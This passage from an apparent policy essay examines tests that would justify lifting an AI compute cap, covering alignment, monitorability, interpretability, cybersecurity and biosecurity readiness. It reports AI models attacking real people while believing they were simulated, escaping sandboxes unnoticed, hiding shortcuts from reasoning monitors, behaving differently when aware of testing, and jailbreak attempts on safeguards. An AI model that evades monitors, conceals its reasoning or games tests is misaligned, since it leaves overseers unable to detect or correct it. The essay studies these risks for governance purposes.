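Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better when AISI and Anthropic repeated the July exercise in simulation. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training are responsible and offers some evidence. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the training or the models' awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the two organisations cannot settle this for one exercise and a few models, with full access to both, a treaty body would struggle to settle it for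 alignment in general.

The opposite mistake happened in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to think nothing is real. This suggests that, for an exit criterion, a failed test should count almost in full and a passed test should count for less.

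A related question is how far the effects of training carry over to situations the developer did not train on. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's account of the July exercise suggests that good behaviour can carry over too, but that claim is in dispute. A readiness test should therefore include situations unlike any the developer trained on, chosen by someone other than the developer.

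### Reading the model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can read it. A readiness test could require a monitor who reads both the reasoning and the actions to catch 99.9% of deliberate violations. The test works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

In October, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But the signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%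 to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed about constant.

This was one small run that led to no product, but it shows how a well-meant penalty can ruin a measurement. A company trying to pass a readiness test would be under far more pressure to make its model's reasoning look clean.

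Even without such a penalty, the written reasoning is becoming less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how far monitors can catch a particular AI system. Several of its measurements, as 凤凰网科技 reports them, have moved the wrong way:

- **Unwritten reasoning:** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems of about six minutes.
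- **Escapes:** In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, a monitor watched only the model's actions. Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a version from before release, with its safeguards off.
- **Omitted reasoning:** Recent models are better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

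The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Looking inside the model

If neither behaviour nor written reasoning is fully reliable, researchers can use interpretability to examine the computation itself. They look for features, which are patterns inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. Finke's version of the test requires a complete list of the features behind a model's outputs, and it would count only for a model above some level of ability.

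Anthropic already does something more modest in its audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness meant that an internal sign of awareness was connected to a concrete choice. By cheema's account, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This figure is more informative than the 96% because it concerns awareness that affected what the model did. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

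The full version might require the listed features to reproduce 99.9% of the model's outputs. That would still leave one output in a thousand unexplained, a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate in the table above, and those outputs could be the dangerous ones. If researchers compile the list from ordinary text, they might also miss a feature that activates only in unusual circumstances. Finke admits that the field has no agreed definition precise enough to serve as a condition. For now, interpretability is better suited to finding problems than to certifying that there are none.

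### Proof

A mathematical proof would avoid sampling. In the proposal that Finke takes as representative, researchers first use interpretability to extract the algorithm that the trained network has learned. They then write the safety requirement in a formal language and attach to the program a proof that it meets the requirement, so that anyone can check the proof by computer. The proof might rule out harmful output or put an upper limit on its probability.

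The test would require developers to prove the safety of a class of systems that provides a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI, so that they could not pass with a toy system. Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as unattainable.

A proof that software meets a requirement can mislead if the requirement is wrong. A computer can check that a program never sends data to an unapproved address. A requirement that an AI never help a poisoner is much harder to write down, because the same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner. A proof about software also doesn't prevent a guard from letting someone copy it.

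However, unlike every other test here, a separate proof for each new model would work no matter how different the model was from its predecessors. Governments could then replace the cap with a rule that a model of any size is legal if its developer supplies the proof.

### Safety cases and a ceiling on risk

Assessors would have to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. They could do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the three arguments that safety cases for advanced AI usually rely on: that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that other measures would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

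All three arguments are harder to make for a larger model, but not equally so. Inability is the easiest to show today, but it will fail first because people want larger models for what they can newly do. Prevention relies heavily on monitoring, which AISI finds is getting harder. A safety case for lifting a cap would therefore have to rest mainly on the third argument, which has the weakest evidence.

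A readiness test would also need a stated level of acceptable risk. AI companies already set necessary conditions for releasing a model, and Finke encourages them to turn these into sufficient conditions that a treaty could use. The existing conditions are a poor starting point. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

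One proposal does give a number. In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four tentative options for the United States:

- a temporary pause on making models more capable
- a rule that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish
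- a rule that companies use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier to help with AI research
- a ceiling on risk, for example that each company must run less than a 1% existential risk per month

The project would start with the pause, move on to one of the next two options, and introduce the ceiling last. It considers the ceiling the best of the four options if the government implements it well. To apply the ceiling, the government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company was below the ceiling.

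#### Where the 1% comes from

The project assumes that, at full speed, it takes 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75%. With the ceiling, it thinks the United States could cut this to around 40% and stay ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%, which is close to the 40% target. The 75% chance at full speed corresponds to a risk of about 2.5% per company-month.

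The total risk depends on how long the period lasts, and the purpose of pacing is to make it longer. If it took 30 months instead of 18, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would run a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly ceiling of a little under 0.6% per company. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on the total as well. The project notes that the early months may be less dangerous than the later ones, in which case the average monthly risk would be below the maximum.

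The 1% monthly ceiling is an estimate of the risk one country could achieve while a rival was catching up, and the project does not find that level acceptable. It expects that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The project contrasts the figure with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the hours of a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate, for a far worse outcome. In the previous section's worked example, lifting the limits at the best moment left a total risk of 1%. Three companies, each at the monthly ceiling, would reach that total in about ten days.

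An international cap that gave researchers several years should aim for a much lower risk ceiling, but no one could confirm from experience that the risk was below it. By the 3/n rule, showing that the monthly risk was below 1% would take 300 company-months without a takeover. That is more than eight years for three companies, and the first takeover would end the experiment. The risk estimate would have to come from the assessors' judgement.

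The project lists the main weaknesses itself:

- The scheme needs competent assessors whose estimates are accurate, and a government that listens to them. Existing outside reviews don't put numbers on the risk.
- Companies will press the assessors to find their models safe, and a bad version of the scheme could crowd out rules that are harder to game.
- A government could use it to punish a company it dislikes, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.
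- Companies would have a reason to keep risk low in the near term, but less reason to do alignment research that pays off years later.
- The assessments may miss harm that a company's work does indirectly, for example when a competitor steals or copies its model.

It is also hard to say when a takeover has happened. The project considers early signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. It prefers the early signs but still finds them somewhat vague.

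Averaging adds a problem the project doesn't list. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate 0.1%, 1% and 10% a month. The average is 3.7%, and the company fails. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average is 0.55%, and it passes. When experts disagree by a factor of a hundred, as they do about AI, the choice of assessors may affect the result more than their findings do.

### From capped models to uncapped ones

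All these tests, apart from a proof that comes with each new model, are limited to models built under the cap, but governments have to decide about models built after it ends. In the earlier example of a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that ends after five years, the first training run afterwards could be 700 times larger than any the tests had covered.

Good results on small models might not carry over to larger ones, even if the tests were honest and the researchers competent. A small model may behave well because any bad plan it tried would fail, while a larger one may see a plan that would work. The larger model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested and at reasoning without writing anything down. In AISI's measurements, these abilities have tended to grow from one generation to the next. The tests are therefore likely to be least reliable for the most capable models, which are the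 ones governments have the greatest need to know about.

Researchers could at least test whether their predictions hold for larger models. They could use models trained with 10²² and 10²³ FLOP to predict how one trained with 10²⁴ will score, write the prediction down, and then train the larger model to check it. If they were wrong about a tenfold increase under the cap, no one should trust them about a 700-fold increase beyond it. Models from before the cap would also help, if governments let researchers keep them, since the largest took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their older designs would make them an imperfect guide, though.

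A more direct approach is to train one model above the cap, in a guarded facility, and test it before anyone else is allowed to build a comparable one. The exemption for safety evaluations in MIRI's draft treaty might allow this. Evaluators could then observe how such a model behaves instead of predicting it, but they would have to create a possibly dangerous model to do so. Other developers might also train their models differently once the cap had risen, so the results might not apply to them.

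#### What raising the cap in steps would achieve

Governments could raise the cap tenfold, then tenfold again, then sevenfold, covering the same 700-fold increase with less extrapolation at each step. Between steps, researchers could observe the new models in real use and gather evidence that no artificial test can provide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for a similar shift, from tests before release towards gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. If something went wrong, governments could stop raising the cap or restore the old one (a snapback).

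The events of July 2026 give this some support. The misbehaviour of Mythos 5 came to light while the damage was still limited, and Anthropic changed its tests as a result. A government raising a cap in steps would be counting on noticeable but survivable failures like that one.

But each step increases effective compute by more than the rise in the cap, because algorithms also improve between decisions. If they make training three times as efficient each year and governments wait two years between decisions, raising the cap tenfold would raise effective compute 90-fold. To limit that increase to tenfold, governments could raise the cap by only about 11%. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, they would have to lower the cap.

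More decisions also mean more chances to be wrong. If each of six smaller steps had an independent 5% chance of letting through a dangerous model, at least one would do so about 26% of the time. The added risk is worth taking if governments can notice the mistake early and reverse it. But if a misaligned model behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to, people would take the success of the earlier steps as a reason to take the last one.

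## Testing whether computer systems are hardened enough

Alignment does not stop criminals from misusing a model or running a stolen one, so a government that wants to lift a cap also needs to know how well ordinary computer systems would withstand attacks. Because every large system has flaws, a more realistic standard than perfect security is that attackers with the newly permitted AI cannot cause catastrophic damage faster than defenders can fix the flaws and recover.

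The damage from a cyberattack depends on how many systems the attackers can break into and how long each one stays down. Suppose a country has 5,000 hospitals, and attackers can shut down the 5% that have not yet fixed a certain flaw. If each takes 14 days to recover, the country loses 3,500 hospital-days. It could cut that to about 500 by fixing the flaw in all but 0.7% of hospitals, or by restoring each one in two days. A good test has to count both kinds of improvement, and someone has to decide in advance how many lost hospital-days would be a catastrophe.

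### Why counting flaws is not enough

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reports that after a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and agreed with the rating for 62%.

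Whether the software is now safe depends on how many flaws are left for an attacker to find, which these totals do not show. A high count can mean that the searchers have better tools or that the code was worse than anyone thought. Two independent searches allow a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, then the first team found half of the second team's flaws. It probably found about half of all the flaws too, so there are about 200, of which about 60 are on neither list. But this assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are too subtle for both teams, the estimate is too low, and a stronger model might find the flaws they missed.

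A count of patches, the corrections that developers publish, is also an imperfect measure, because outsiders can confirm very little of it and a patch protects nobody until users install it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had some good reasons for both. Many reports were recent, developers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is disclosed, and publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But when VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, searched the public catalogue, it found only 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and one explicitly attributed to Glasswing.

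### Attack time against patching time

A better measure compares how soon attacks begin with how soon users install the patch. Attackers are currently well ahead. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Moody's found that flaws attackers are known to be using take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

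Other estimates of the attackers' speed differ widely, partly because they use different averages and start the clock at different moments:

- The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, gives a median of 771 days from disclosure to the first observed attack in 2018, and 84 days in 2021 (Resilient Cyber).
- Tom's Hardware cites the dashboard's mean instead, which fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. The 2021 mean is about four times the median because attackers took years to use some of the flaws.
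- Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* has an estimated mean of minus seven days. On average, then, the attacks came first.
- VulnCheck found that attackers had used almost 30% of the flaws first exploited in 2025 on or before the day each received its official number. Its researcher Patrick Garrity cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some of these were already public by then.

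A readiness test would have to specify which average and starting point to use before anyone knew the results. Otherwise, each side could choose the figure that suited it.

If users patch half of the remaining systems every h days, the share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/h). If attacks start on day 5, 89% of systems are still exposed when h = 30, compared with about 31% when h = 3.

| How fast users patch | Exposed after 1 day | After 5 days | After 30 days |
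|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the rest every 87 days | 99% | 96% | 79% |
| Half of the rest every 30 days | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| Half of the rest every 3 days | 79% | 31% | 0.1% |
| The same, but 5% of systems never get the patch | 80% | 35% | 5.1% |

To get exposure down to 1% by day 5, users would have to patch half of the remaining systems every 18 hours. Even that might be too slow, because in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If users patched half of the remaining systems every three days, 99.5% would still be exposed after 31 minutes.

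Faster patching therefore helps but is not enough on its own. Anthropic also recommends measures that work whether or not a patch arrives in time, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help defenders spot an intruder. A test that measured only patching would miss these protections.

### The machines that nobody patches

The last row of the table adds a small group of old machines that never get the patch. The median time to patch rises only from 3.0 to 3.2 days, but after 30 days about fifty times as many machines are still exposed. An official who compared two countries by their medians would think them equally safe. A mean could be even more misleading, because people usually calculate it only from installed patches, which leaves out the old machines.

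Unpatched machines are often ones that people depend on. A hospital scanner may run software that its maker stopped supporting years ago, and a water company may be unable to switch off a pump controller to update it. Attackers can also look for the weakest machine in a building. If each of a hospital's 20 devices has an independent 5% chance of being unpatched, there is a 64% chance that at least one is open to attack. At 0.1% per device, that chance falls to 2%.

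Some evidence suggests that firms leave many flaws open almost indefinitely. The security company Detectify studied 1,293 firms and found that 86% to 97% of the open flaws rated critical or high were more than 90 days old (Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). If new flaws appeared at a steady rate and firms fixed half of the remaining ones every 87 days, the share would be only about 49%. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

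The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, Verizon found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws detected on their systems, and that repairs were getting slower. In a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. Overall scores can hide such delays, a risk reflected in the headline of Zorz (2026), *EU cyber scores look healthy*.

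A pass mark might require that no more than 1% of critical systems are still exposed to a flaw 14 days after its patch comes out. Machines that cannot be patched would count as exposed unless their owners had isolated them from the network. Inspectors would first need a list of the critical systems. They can scan whatever is connected to the internet, but they would need the owners' help to find offline equipment, such as an old controller in a basement.

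### Attacking copies of real networks

The most direct test is to build a realistic copy of the network at a power company, water supplier, hospital or bank, and let the strongest available AI attack it. Security researchers call such a copy a cyber range. UK AISI has two ranges that simulate multi-step attacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

This shows that AI can carry out a long attack, but solving an exercise doesn't show that it could cause a blackout. To stand in for a real utility, a range would need a utility's old equipment and configuration mistakes, and staff who notice the attack and respond. The score should then measure damage, such as how many days homes go without water, because an intruder whom the staff remove after an hour might do very little.

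The 3/n rule from the alignment tests also applies here. If the AI makes 300 independent attempts and never causes a catastrophic failure, the true rate is probably below 1% per attempt. That would not be reassuring if thousands of criminals could each make an attempt for a few dollars. Utilities also differ, so testers should copy a random sample of them, including some of the worst run. They should isolate the test range completely, because Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in about a fifth of the runs in AISI's July exercise.

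Recovery from an attack needs separate drills. M-Trends describes criminals who disable all of an organisation's virtual machines (the simulated computers that run much of its software) at once by attacking the storage they depend on. The victim then has to pay a ransom or rebuild its systems. A useful drill would start with the main systems and any connected backups already gone.

Drills at one site can also make recovery look too easy. In the example above, attackers shut down 250 hospitals. If each takes two days to restore but specialists can work on only 20 at a time, the last hospital reopens after 26 days. The country loses about 3,400 hospital-days, compared with 500 if all the hospitals could be restored at once. A drill therefore has to test how many organisations can recover at the same time with the staff and spare equipment that would be available.

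### Safer code

The measures so far depend on how skilled the attackers are, but some ways of writing software remove whole classes of flaws regardless of who is attacking. Memory-safe programming languages stop a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't touch, a common source of serious flaws. Formal verification goes further and proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A readiness test could measure what share of critical code has one or both protections.

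AI may make it much cheaper to rewrite old code in memory-safe languages. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists this among the jobs that Anthropic's models can do. But the share of lines that are memory-safe is a poor measure of how hardened a program is. If 90% of a program is memory-safe and the other 10% handles every message from the internet, an attacker will concentrate on the 10%. It would be better to count how many of the parts that outsiders can reach are memory-safe.

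Proofs also depend on their assumptions. A program verified to implement an encryption method correctly may still leave data unprotected if the method is mathematically weak.

### When Anthropic widened access to Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos was a small trial of an exit criterion. The company restricted access to a dangerous capability, said what would have to change, and then widened access. Unlike a compute control, this was a limit the company placed on its own product.

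Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), made wider use of the model depend on progress with safeguards that detect and block its most dangerous outputs. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it repeated this and added about 150 organisations to the project, including many in power, water and healthcare, industries with few members in the first group. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards it now judged robust enough.

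Anthropic based that judgement on tests of the safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets round the safeguards on a wide range of tasks. However, UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. When the safeguards detect a risky request about hacking or biology, an older and weaker model answers it. Only approved defenders received Mythos 5, a version without the hacking safeguards.

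So Anthropic widened access when it judged that its safeguards were ready, without requiring that defenders be ready too. Many of the new power, water and healthcare partners had been in the project for only a week. Anthropic estimated that its scan of open-source code had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. To patch 3,900 flaws in that time, developers would have to fix between 11 and 21 a day. Between the start of the project and 22 May, they had fixed fewer than two a day. Anthropic expected the pace to rise, but the gap suggests that waiting for defenders would have meant a long delay.

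Releasing the model anyway was reasonable if the safeguards worked, because attackers would then gain little from it. That argument does not apply when a compute cap ends, because some developers would add no safeguards or would publish their models' weights, so defenders have to be ready for models without safeguards.

Anthropic's condition also had no pass mark. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the two models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but officials seemed to believe that someone had found a way round the safeguards. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had exposed a few minor, known flaws. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after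 a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic brought the models back with an extra filter to block attempts to write attacks (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

The government had in effect used a snapback, which worked within hours because one company controlled all copies of the model. The government could not have recalled a model whose weights were already public. A published pass mark might have prevented the dispute, or at least made clear what the two sides disagreed about.

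Access to the less guarded models has since widened in stages. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who have to apply and qualify.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

The second trial began on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) takes their statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent.

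The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the versions standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moved earlier.

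That is a date for finishing, but neither company has defined in the statement what counts as finished or named who will check. Three days earlier, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had joined the two companies in supporting the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) contains no common deadline.

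Part of the move to new cryptography would be easy to measure. An outsider can try to connect to a website using only the old methods. If the site accepts, its owner has not finished, even if 99% of visitors already use the new ones. Only the owner or an auditor with access can check a company's payment terminals, backups and software updates for old methods. The last systems to change will be a problem here too, because some devices cannot accept new cryptography at all. Changing methods now also will not protect messages that someone has already recorded under the old ones.

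The companies are also withholding the methods behind their findings and have not named the algorithms. This denies attackers a head start, but it also prevents most organisations from working out which of their systems to change first. They have to trust the government's advice and replace everything it lists. A readiness test for computer security would often face the same conflict, because evidence that a system is weak also shows how to attack it.

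### Does readiness expire?

Each of these tests uses the best attackers of its day, and a stronger model may find flaws that they missed. Results from 2026 make this a serious objection to any readiness test. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148. A clean result from the earlier model would therefore have been little evidence that the browser was secure. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. By the 3/n rule, five million clean trials put the failure rate below one in 1.7 million, but only for the kinds of trials the tools ran, and Mythos tried something different.

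Flaws may eventually run out, at least in mature software. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued that AI could end the era of zero-days, flaws that attackers find before the developers do. Developers can use the same AI tools to check new code before they release it. An end to zero-days is plausible for a browser with a large staff and automatic updates, but much less so for a pump controller that nobody has updated since 2009.

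A safety margin would partly solve this problem. Before governments raise a cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, they could run the tests with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP. Some models from before the cap may be that large, which would avoid the need to train a new one, but their older algorithms would make the real margin less than tenfold. The margin also shrinks as algorithms improve, so a pass would need an expiry date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it lasts one.

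Extra compute may also be the wrong way to measure the safety margin, because nobody knows how much a tenfold increase improves a model's hacking ability. Governments could add a second margin by requiring that the stronger model cause, in testing, less than a tenth of the damage that would count as catastrophic.

Neither margin helps much with cryptography, where one mathematical discovery can defeat a method everywhere at once. Tests can instead measure how quickly organisations can replace a method. A country that needs three months to change its cryptography could withstand such a discovery, provided that defenders learn of it before attackers do, but one that needs ten years is vulnerable even if all its cryptography is secure today.

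The same is true of computer security in general, which is why the standard at the start of this section is about speed. A claim that critical software has no serious flaws could become false the day a stronger model appears, whereas a claim that defenders can fix a new flaw within days, and restore whatever attackers damage in the meantime, can stay true through many such discoveries. It becomes false if a new model finds thousands of flaws at once and attackers get it as soon as defenders do. Governments that raise a cap could therefore require developers to give each stronger model to defenders first, for a period based on how long the last round of repairs took.

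## Testing whether biological defences are ready

Many defences against disease are physical objects, such as air filters, which someone has to install in every building that needs one. Inspectors can count these objects, but putting them all in place takes years, whereas a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight.

The test is whether people would notice an outbreak early and keep it below catastrophic size, even if someone started it deliberately with help from an AI model that had no safeguards. Governments would have to decide in advance what counts as catastrophic, for instance a million deaths worldwide.

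Today's defences fall well short of this. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) predicts that the response to an attack in the near future would look much like the response to Covid-19, with people staying at home and waiting for vaccines. Staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote the plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

It is less certain how much AI adds to the danger. Sentinel Bio helped fund an eight-week trial in which 153 beginners did laboratory work related to making a virus. AI models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks, but participants with access to them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Sentinel Bio's staff would bet that later trials will find a real effect.

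### What it takes to stop an outbreak

An outbreak grows when R, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1. Cutting transmission by 70% lowers an R of 3 to 0.9, so the outbreak shrinks, but it lowers an R of 6 only to 1.8, so the outbreak keeps growing. To shrink an outbreak, the cut has to exceed 1 − 1/R, which is 67% when R is 3 and 83% when R is 6. A pass mark therefore has to specify how contagious a disease the defences should be able to stop.

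Getting R just below 1 still allows many further infections. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when the measures begin. With R at 0.9, they infect 900 others, who infect 810, and so on, for a total of 9,000 further infections. With R at 0.5, the total is only 1,000.

Early detection reduces all these numbers. If cases double every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days (3 × log₂10 = 9.97), so noticing an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 10,000 gains about ten days. If R then falls to 0.9, earlier detection also prevents 81,000 later infections.

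No single measure is likely to achieve all this, so a readiness test would need several pass marks. In the table below, the DNA screening figures are IFP's targets for 2030, and the 100-day figure comes from an existing international goal. The other figures are invented for illustration.

| Defence | What inspectors would measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Companies that screen orders and customers; companies that spot dangerous orders in authorised tests | Over 80%; 90% |
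| Surveillance | Infections in a large city before anyone raises the alarm | Under 1,000 in nine out of ten blind tests |
| Tests, treatments and vaccines | Days from the alarm to authorisation, and to wide use | 100; 200 |
| Respirators | Essential workers who have one that fits, stored where they work | 95%, with supplies for 200 days |
| Indoor air | Schools, hospitals, shops and offices that meet a clean-air standard on a random visit | 80% |

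### Who screens DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders check what the customer is ordering and who the customer is. Screening should reduce the number of deliberate outbreaks, but it does nothing against natural ones.

The industry might already meet the 80% target if it is measured by orders, but could be years away if it is measured by companies. The main industry consortium has 36 members with about 80% of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, and ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. But IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, and the consortium's members are only 18% of them. Some non-members also screen, so the share of companies that screen is probably higher. The share of companies is the better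 measure of security, because customers who want to avoid screening can choose a company that doesn't screen.

IFP's target comes from a model of a would-be attacker who repeatedly tries to buy DNA. Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% hardly reduces the risk, but above 50 to 60% the benefit rises quickly, partly because screening deters attackers. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but thefts fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars did.

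RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) also finds that near-universal coverage brings disproportionately large gains. It estimates a net benefit of €193 million a year from voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion from making screening a condition of EU research money, and €4.6 billion from a legal requirement. A gift from Sentinel Bio partly funded RAND's work, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

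If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those did it well, 72% of companies would stop a dangerous order. The other 28% would not, so the targets depend heavily on deterrence and on what the police do with reports of stopped orders. A readiness test should also measure the police response. Sentinel Bio is still looking to develop ways to pass such warnings to the authorities.

Several authorised tests have found current screening too weak to stop a determined buyer, according to IFP. Most of the results are unpublished, partly to avoid exposing particular weaknesses, and IFP also wants outsiders to remain unsure which companies screen. This secrecy is sensible for security, but if screening were an exit criterion, the public would have to trust a finding it could not check. At the end of 2025, *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* found no accepted way to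 verify that a company screens effectively, so even a certifier with full access would have had no agreed method to use.

A US policy issued on 5 November 2026 should help. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NIST will write the standards and run realistic tests of suppliers and their screening software, rather than rely on companies' assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's work depends on future budgets. European law does not yet require screening, although the proposed EU Biotech Act would. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that some countries have no screening framework.

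The targets may also become outdated. In November 2026, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian repeated Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, but warned that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of recent technical advances. An exit criterion written in June 2026 would therefore have needed revision within five months. They are working on better screening, and say they would give it a lower priority if it became much less reliable than they had hoped.

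### How early anyone would notice

A surveillance system can look for new diseases by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater or in swabs from patients and travellers. The most useful measure of its performance is how many people are infected before it raises the alarm.

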